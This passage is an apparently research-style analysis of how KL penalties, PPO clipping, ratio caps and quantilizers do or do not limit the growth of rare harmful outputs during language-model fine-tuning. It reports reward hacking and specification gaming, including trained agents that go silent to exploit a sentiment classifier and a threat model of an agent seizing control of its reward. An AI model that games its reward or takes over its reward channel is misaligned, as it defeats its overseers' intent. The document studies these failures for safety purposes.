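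The band's upper limit also has no effect once a token's old probability is above 0.83, because 1.2 times that probability is greater than 1. *BandPO* points out that the same limit allows a token at 0.08 to rise by only 0.016.

Small ratios multiply across the tokens of an answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole text becomes 1.2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 83 million times, even though PPO would not clip any of the tokens. For example, if the probability of every token rises from 0.8 to 0.96, the probability of the whole text rises from about two in ten billion to 1.7%.

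Language-model training usually generates answers with one program and computes gradients with another. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The discrepancy can be large in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few parts of the network and a rounding error can change which parts are used. Li and colleagues describe a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. If the training program assigns the higher probability, the ratio is about 900. PPO doesn't clip that ratio when the advantage is negative, so the discrepancy produces a gradient about 900 times the normal size.

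Ignoring any token with an extreme ratio prevents the enormous gradient but doesn't bring the two policies closer together. The bounds on reward depend on the largest divergence between the policies in any context the model could reach, so deleting a term from the training objective doesn't tighten the bounds.

### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues discard any answer containing a token that exceeds their KL threshold. They reason that one badly mismatched token makes everything after it unreliable as evidence about the new policy. They can check the threshold exactly because they store the probabilities from the generating program.

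They acknowledge that discarding answers adds little to the proof. Their bound requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach. If it does, there is nothing to discard, and if it doesn't, the bound does not apply to the run. Discarding answers still helps test this assumption, and they suggest checking whether at least 70% of answers pass. It also removes the most erratic gradients. But a high pass rate cannot show that the divergence stays below the threshold in contexts the sampled answers never reached, such as a harmful request absent from the training prompts.

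The thresholds in the experiments were also far looser than those in the theory. Li and colleagues used a maximum KL of 0.05 per token, but even their best bound was already too large to rule anything out at a value 500 times smaller. The method still worked well when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Ordinary PPO clipping widened the gap between the two programs and hurt the scores, whereas discarding answers kept the gap small, and scores on a competition mathematics test improved. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the worst token and 0.002 for the average each failed alone but succeeded when combined, which suggests that rare large deviations and slow general drift both need a limit.

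### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues kept PPO's token-by-token approach but replaced the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the two policies. In the simplest version, the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Once the change exceeds a threshold δ, their method blocks any update that would make it larger. The next table shows the probability at which each rule removes a token's gradient.

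| Old probability | Ratio clipping, ε = 0.2 | Change in probability, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, rising | 0.0012 | 0.151 |
| 0.08, rising | 0.096 | 0.23 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.792 | 0.84 |

The new rule is stricter for common tokens and far looser for rare ones.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. Their method did, while methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. The collapse came from at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 brought the collapse back.

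The choice of policy to measure from also mattered. Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and apply the limit to those. When Qi and colleagues made this one change to their own stable method, it collapsed too. Training can therefore fail even when the limit is satisfied, because the distance is measured from a slightly different policy than the one that produced the data.

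Blocking an update still does not bring a token back once it is outside the limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, address this with a penalty that multiplies each token's gradient by a weight. When an update would move the token further from its old probability, the weight is

1 − |new probability − old probability| / δ.

The gradient starts at full strength, fades to zero at the limit and reverses beyond it. When an update would bring the token back, the correction is stronger than usual. In six training set-ups, this method was at least as accurate on mathematics as the best alternative.

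However, Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5, even though a probability cannot change by more than 1. If 12.5 is the δ in their formula, the weight always stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient never reverses, so the good results did not come from enforcing a limit. But 12.5 may refer to a quantity on a different scale.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places most of these methods in one scheme. Each method combines a measure of divergence with a way to estimate it from samples. PPO, for example, estimates the total variation distance from a single token. The paper's best combination uses KL divergence and weights each token's contribution by its probability under the old policy. It averaged 41.5 on four mathematics benchmarks and 59.7 on four coding benchmarks, compared with 27.7 and 52.4 for GRPO, a common version of PPO that scores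 each answer against others to the same prompt.

These substantial gains are in capability. The main experiments in all five language-model papers, from *BandPO* to Cai and colleagues, measure training stability, reward and benchmark scores, but not refusals or harmful replies. Qi and colleagues come closest, with two experiments in which a learned reward model scored open-ended replies. Their method raised that reward faster than GRPO did, but a learned reward is only a proxy, so faster progress on it could be good or bad for safety.

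Some of the changes may leave the company worse off. Several of these methods relax the limit on rare tokens, because useful new reasoning often begins with a token that the old model seldom chose. In a well-behaved chat model, the first token of a harmful reply is often rare too. With Cai and colleagues' settings, a token with a probability of 0.001 can become ten times as likely within a round before a general cap on the ratio takes effect, whereas ordinary clipping removes the incentive to raise it further once it is 1.2 times as likely. They also dropped the KL penalty from every method they compared, so those runs had no anchored limit to compensate for the looser per-step limit.

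## How far rare harmful actions can grow within a small change

Suppose that the premises about enforcement and coverage hold, so that a training run stays within its limit and the limit covers the request that worries the company. The argument for safety still depends on the rare-events premise, which is that a small average change rules out a large rise in rare harm. Arithmetic alone is enough to test this premise.

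### Two outcomes

Let p be the probability that the reference model gives a harmful reply to some request, and q the probability after training. Sort all possible replies into two groups, harmful and harmless. The KL divergence between the models is then the sum of two parts. One is the divergence between the pairs (q, 1−q) and (p, 1−p), and the other is the average divergence within the groups. The second part can't be negative, so

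q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(new‖reference).

This is a case of the general rule that processing the outputs of two distributions in the same way never increases the divergence between them. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) lists this rule among the basic properties of such measures.

If p is one in a million, q can reach about 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat (the unit that natural logarithms give). Under a limit of 0.01 nats, it can reach about 0.16%, which is still a 1,600-fold increase. A service that sends a million replies a day could go from one harmful reply a day to as many as 95,000 under the looser limit, or 1,600 under the tighter one.

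These figures are the tightest possible, because some policy attains them. If training multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by one factor and the probability of every harmless reply by another, the divergence within each group is zero and the inequality becomes an equality.

A KL limit permits so much growth because raising a rare event's probability from p to q adds a KL divergence of only roughly q × ln(q/p). The growth factor q/p appears only inside the logarithm, so a much safer starting point hardly helps. If p were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, a limit of 1 nat would still allow the harm's probability to reach 4.3%. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles, the company would need a KL limit of about 0.0000004 nats.

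These budgets apply to a whole reply. Divergences add up over the tokens, so a budget of 1 nat averages 0.001 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer. Harmful behavior that starts out less rare grows by a smaller factor but can end up more frequent. If the reference model answers a harmful request 0.7% of the time, which was Llama's average rate before fine-tuning in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, that rate could rise to 2.2% within a budget of 0.01 nats and to 33% within 1 nat.

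Random drift would be very unlikely to produce these worst cases. Something in training would have to push the model specifically towards the harmful replies, as a badly chosen reward might.

### Other measures of distance

The next table compares different limits for a harm with an initial probability of one in a million.

| Limited quantity | Limit | Highest probability of harm after training |
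|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (new model first) | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| Forward KL (reference model first) | 1 nat | 63% |
| Forward KL | 0.01 nats | 1.0% |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.14% |
| Largest probability ratio | 2.718 (e) | 0.00027% |

Forward KL limits harm least effectively, because a new harmful behavior increases the divergence only by making harmless replies less likely. Under a limit on total variation distance, the probability of harm can rise from p by as much as the limit, so the limit would have to be about one in a million to keep harm that rare.

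Chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the squared amount by which the probability ratio differs from 1, over the outputs of the reference model:

χ² = Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)²,

where P is the new model and Q the reference. Squaring makes large ratios expensive. From an inequality in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) it follows that q ≤ √(p(1+χ²)), which gives the 0.14% in the table. (Solving the two-outcome case exactly lowers this to 0.10%.) A safer starting point now helps more, since a p a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller. But the permitted harm is still over a thousand times what it was.

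A cap on the probability ratio is the only limit in the table that keeps a very rare event very rare. If no output can become more than e times as likely, then no set of outputs can either, so an event with probability p rises to at most e × p. For example, a probability of one in a million rises to at most about 2.7 in a million.

KL, chi-squared and the ratio cap all belong to one family. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

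D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1+χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. An inequality in *Renyi Differential Privacy* bounds the probability of harm after an update by (e^D × p)^((α−1)/α), where D is the divergence and p is the probability of harm before the update. If D is limited to 1 nat and p is one in a million, the bound is about 1,600 in a million at order 2, 67 in a million at order 4 and 10 in a million at order 10.

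*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) applies a ratio cap to a different rare bad output, copying a protected work. Its safe reference is a model trained without access to that work. If every output is at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, copying is also at most 2^k times as likely, and the safe model would usually have only a tiny chance of reproducing a long text. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this condition and still enable verbatim copying. The cap compares the two models on one prompt at a time, so it doesn't protect against a prompt that leads the safe model itself to produce the text. The company has the same problem if some cleverly worded request already gets harmful answers from its reference model.

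The band in PPO applies to the probability ratios of single tokens, and the experiments on clipping showed that these ratios often leave it during training. A ratio cap on whole answers is much stricter. If every token of a 100-token answer becomes more likely by the same factor, a cap of e lets each become only 1% more likely.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of agent that stays within such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may well choose one that causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer instead ranks the actions of a reference distribution by estimated reward and draws one at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities.

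Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the reference / f.

The designer doesn't have to know how harmful each action is. With f = 10%, a harm with a probability of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000, even if every harmful action scores highly. The KL divergence of this quantilizer from its reference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow the same harm to reach 20%. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how much rare harm can grow, which depends on whether the change in probability is spread thinly over many actions or concentrated on a few.

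Quantilizing also earns the most reward possible under a given cap on the ratio because, as *when to use quantilization* explains, it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

The cap lowers the average reward a policy can reach. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve. A policy that selects only from the top 10% of actions averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best policy within 2.3 nats of KL averages 2.15. Narrowing the selection to the top 1% raises the average to 2.67, and narrowing it to the top 0.1% raises it to 3.37, but each step makes the possible harm ten times larger.

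Lowering f eventually adds more risk than gain. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the explicit reward plus a hidden part that the designer failed to specify. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the reference's performance by k on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/f. Take the same bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let k be 0.1. Copying the reference then guarantees −0.1, while a quantilizer guarantees 0.90 at f = 20%, 0.75 at 10% and −7.3 at 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that this gives the designer a knob that seems to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Because nobody knows k in advance, the designer can't tell when to stop lowering f.

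*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted reference distribution would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds other agents. The first objection applies to every anchored limit, while the second matters mainly for systems far more autonomous than the company's chat model.

A quantilizer's guarantee about overall performance can also fail when the reference's actions have hidden benefits. If those actions do a lot of hidden harm and an equal amount of hidden good, a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or plain maximization has a better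 guarantee than a quantilizer. The cap on the probability of a specified harm still holds in all these cases, because a probability is never negative.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for being far to the right when its real task was to reach the finish quickly. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human runs. On every task, an agent trained only to maximize the flawed reward exploited it and performed poorly, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the human runs only in Hopper, a jumping task, with f = 1%. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand runs only approximate a quantilizer, so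 the cap may not have held in these experiments.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing where some states report a false reward. Suppose 100 states report a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them are worth nothing. A quantilizing agent that divides its time evenly among the 100 earns a true reward of at least 0.855 on average, while a maximizer may settle in one of the five and earn nothing. The quantilizing agent may give up much of the observed reward to get this protection.

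A language model has too many possible answers to rank them all, but sampling can approximate the method. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n, so its probability grows at most n-fold. For example, best-of-16 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harmful answer to at most 16 in a million.

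The company could impose a cap on a model it has already trained, since both the trained model and the reference model assign an exact probability to any finished text. It would draw an answer from the trained model and divide the answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model. If this ratio exceeded the cap, the company would keep the answer with probability cap/ratio and otherwise replace it with a new one from the reference model. No answer could then be more than cap + 1 times as likely as under the reference model. But useful training also raises the ratios for whole answers, often enormously, so the company would probably lose much of what the training had added.

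### Huge rewards at a tiny KL divergence

Rare harm reaches its worst case only if something pushes the model towards it, and the reward can do that. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty protects a model against errors in its reward. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an extreme value falls as the value grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

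The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since outputs scoring above t now occur with frequency c/t, the average reward is at least about c. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/tail), where tail is the reference's probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

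To see this in numbers, suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Its average reward is 1.5.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t, reference | Share above t, new policy | Average reward | KL, in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 151.5 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,501.5 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

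In each successive row of the table, the reward is about ten times higher and the KL divergence is smaller. Training with a KL penalty would therefore favor the most extreme policy, which has both the highest reward and the lowest divergence.

If the true value V is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero keeps its average near its starting value. The model gets an extremely high score but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the proof to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

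Such a policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time. In the last row of the table, 999,999 outputs in a million are ordinary. The remaining one could be harmless nonsense or seriously harmful, depending on what the reward overrates, which the theorem does not specify. Kwa and colleagues also point out that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. They think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow. With a fixed cap on KL, however, they expect the true value to end up near that of the base model, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the reward without increasing the KL divergence. Their argument is plausible, but it comes from a toy model and they did not prove it.

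### When light tails rescue the penalty

If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a bounded KL divergence keeps its average bounded. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When the true value V and the error X are independent, training selects for true value exactly as it would with a perfect reward, but it also selects for error.

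Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value. The true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. As the score required for selection rises, nearly all the selected outputs come from this middle range and have a large positive error, so their average true value falls back to zero.

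To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores given by two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores on Llama's text were roughly bell-shaped and so light-tailed, as were the smaller model's scores on random text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were light-tailed. A targeted search for high-scoring sequences found nothing worth exploiting, since a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

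This is reassuring about those two models, but 16,000 samples reveal little about outputs with a probability of one in a million. No search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that earlier experiments found true quality falling as optimization continued. Their positive theorem rules this out if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

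Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues analyse selecting all outputs that score above a threshold, which is equivalent to quantilizing with a small f. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to that of the reference as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer would then take on a growing risk of harm for no real benefit. *Another view of quantilizers* suggests a reason to be less selective: a metric that correlates with a goal in ordinary cases often stops doing so at its extreme values.

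Making the reward bounded or light-tailed prevents the catastrophe, but it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

### Penalties that grow with the ratio

Even when rewards are bounded, a KL penalty can let a rare output become much more likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies that maximize reward under different penalties. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β can make an output up to exp(R/β) times as likely as before. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. A harmful output that had a one-in-a-million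 probability and earned the full reward could rise to 2.2% under the KL penalty, and to something like 11 in a million under the combined penalty.

This result is stronger than the one for a chi-squared limit in the earlier table, because the bounded reward restricts how much the model can gain from any one output. However, it describes the ideal solution, which a training run may not reach.

Huang and colleagues implemented the combined penalty as a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They proved that, with enough data, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the preference data cover well. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a standard statistical model of how people choose between answers, and a model class that contains the ideal policy. Like the trust-region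 theorems, the guarantee concerns average reward and does not bound a specified harm.

For heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 rules out unbounded growth of the reward. They assume that the reward under the reference model has sub-Weibull tails, meaning that the probability of deviating from the average by more than x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1 this includes heavy tails. Their bound is

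average reward − reference average ≤ C × (2^(1/θ) × (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the spread of the reward and c depends on α and θ. The heavier the tail, the faster the bound grows. With θ = 0.25 it grows with the fourth power of the divergence. It also stays above 2C when the two policies are identical, so it excludes catastrophe without promising that a small change has a small effect.

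The assumption excludes power laws such as the 1/x³ tail in the example above, which fall more slowly than any sub-Weibull tail. A chi-squared limit still works in that example because the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference, and that standard deviation is 0.87. Limiting χ² to 1 rules out the policies in the table, whose χ² values range from 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. This argument would also fail if the tail were heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite.

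Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit of order α. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs, the policy gives zero probability to every output that scores below some threshold s and multiplies the probability of each other output by a factor proportional to (reward − s)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, the factor rises linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL limit it would rise exponentially. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so every output above the threshold gets the same factor and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

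In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward model as the proxy and used a stronger one to judge the results. Ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the judge's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and levelled off.

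All these runs used a penalty weight of 1. Since a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, the same weight restrains the model more at higher orders. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger weight would have been a fairer comparison.

A second experiment used heavy tails that arose from the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for token sequences with abnormally high scores, which can produce nonsensical text. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off. Sampling ordinary text, as Kwa and colleagues did, can therefore miss a tail that an optimizer will find. But both experiments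 used another reward model to judge the results, and neither measured how often the trained models gave harmful replies.

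## Imperfect reference models and imperfect rewards

The most widely used anchored limit is the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model‖reference model),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The reference is often a model that has learned to imitate good example answers. A model that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for the penalty. In practice, each token costs β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its reference probability, and the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer.

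The argument for the penalty as a safety measure is that it is large for actions the reference almost never takes. Always giving a particular answer incurs a penalty of 0.7β if the reference gives it half the time and 13.8β if the reference gives it once in a million times. Limits on total variation distance lack this property. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

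Rare harms can become much more likely within a KL limit, especially if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a limit of 10 nats for a whole answer allows the probability of a harm to rise from one in a million to 76%. The penalty's value also depends on the assumption that the starting model is safe.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty to a base model. That is no longer true of all published recipes. The penalty remains popular in RLHF, but much of today's reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) notes that this kind of training often has little or no KL term.

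The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on an open Chinese model, describes a KL penalty with an improved estimator, but adds that a weak penalty or none can work better in domains such as mathematics. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports very similar settings for its specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, reports dropping the penalty because the team's two GPUs did not have enough memory for a reference model.

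Other recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace its reference with the current model. These resets make an anchored limit more like a per-step limit, so small movements can accumulate again. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed reference can hold training back. A policy can come close to the highest reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty may allow the best answers to become extremely rare during training, even while the average reward rises. In the paper's example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and the penalty starts to pull the policy back only after that answer has almost disappeared. The theorem is about reward, but it also means that a company can't count on a weak fixed penalty to preserve the good answers its model already gives.

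Resets also seem to produce better models. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), they outperformed both a fixed penalty and one that weakened on a schedule. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) added resets to direct preference optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its win rate on a general chat benchmark rose from 18.2% to 27.7%. The paper also compared versions of a smaller model at the same KL divergence from the original. Those trained with an updated reference scored higher on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness, so models equally far from the original can evidently behave quite differently.

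### Staying close to an imitation

A company could avoid resets and strictly limit how far its model moves from one fixed reference model. But that reference model is usually an imitation of the people who wrote its training text, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a model can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people.

Suppose that a person never takes a certain action, and that an imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The imitator is good by the usual standard, since KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005. If the trained policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖person) contains the term 0.005 × ln(0.005/0), which is infinite. For any tolerance ε up to 1, if the imitator and the policy both take the action with probability ε/2, the first two divergences are at most ε and the third is still infinite. KL divergence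 therefore does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

Training a model to predict human text makes only the forward divergence, KL(person‖model), small, and this divergence hardly penalizes the model for giving a little probability to things nobody would write. In the example, the model gives the forbidden action a probability of 0.5%. An optimizer with a budget of 1 nat could raise that to 30%, and one with 5.3 nats could take the action every time.

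The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of a program that computes it, so simpler hypotheses get more weight.

1. The imitator must keep an open mind about new situations. For any hypothesis about the person, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts that the person will maximize a given reward. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the original's. Until the event happens, no data can change that ratio, because the two make identical predictions.

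2. Maximizing a reward is a simple behaviour, in the sense that a short program can describe it: search for the actions that score highest. The twin's program therefore does not have to be much longer.

3. An optimizer can use the twin's weight cheaply. After the event, the imitator gives a probability of about one in a million to reward-maximizing behaviour. Switching to that behaviour costs 20 bits, or about 14 nats, and continuing costs almost nothing, because the imitator soon expects it to continue.

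Theorem 1 generalizes this. Once an unprecedented event happens, some policy comes arbitrarily close to the highest expected reward, as judged by the imitator's own predictions of the world, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining lifetime stays below a bound. Up to a constant factor, that bound is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and one number that depends on the target reward and the history so far, plus a constant for the search program. The bound holds even if the people the model imitates would never behave that way.

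More imitation data barely helps, because the bound does not depend directly on the amount of data. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

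The theorem is about reward, and it implies harm only if we also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can secure its reward permanently only by taking control of that reward away from people, and that is intelligent enough to realize this. That description may fit some future agents, but it fits most chat training poorly.

The size of the bound is another weakness of the theorem. Cohen and colleagues call the constant in the bound small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 200 bytes of code is 1,600 bits, or about 1,100 nats, so the theorem does not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe.

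Cohen and colleagues tested budgets of that size on a language model, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which has only learned to predict text, as the reference policy. In conversations of 256 tokens, the trained agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and the agent's reward, between 0 and 1, rose with that score. They had trouble tuning an ordinary per-token penalty. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

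With a budget of 20 nats, the agents playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agents stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the plain Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

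Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations. If they are right, a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. Lengthening the conversation without raising the limit on total KL did not make silence less frequent, although the average KL per token fell. A small average per token is therefore little reassurance if the total allows one lasting change in behavior.

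The experiment supports the claims that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour and that an optimizer can shift to that behaviour while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether near-optimal behaviour is generally simple. They ran only seven agents and discarded one because it had learned too little.

### An imitator that asks for help

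Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps only the hypotheses with the most weight after seeing the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It assigns the rest of the probability to asking a human for help. Suppose two hypotheses remain, and the person refuses a request 99% of the time and otherwise complies under one, but always refuses under the other. The imitator then refuses 99% of the time, never complies, and asks for help 1% of the time.

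If the true description of the person is among the surviving hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every log-ratio measured from the imitator is then at least as large as the one measured from the person, so

KL(policy‖person) ≤ KL(policy‖imitator),

and a budget that holds for the imitator also holds for the person. Earlier work by Cohen and two other researchers proves that the requests for help become rare over time.

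Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so this half of the paper has no experiment. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. The method also keeps a policy close to the demonstrators' behavior, including their faults.

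### Limiting the states a policy reaches

Most output limits compare the probabilities of actions, but harm often depends on what the actions lead to. Suppose an insulin pump decides every few minutes whether to give a small dose. The reference policy gives a dose with probability 0.50. The reward subtracts the cost of insulin, and training lowers the probability to 0.45. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per decision. But after 1,000 decisions, the reference policy has given about 500 doses and the new policy about 450. Either total typically varies by only about 16 by chance. If the patient's glucose depends on the total, the two policies lead to quite different states of health.

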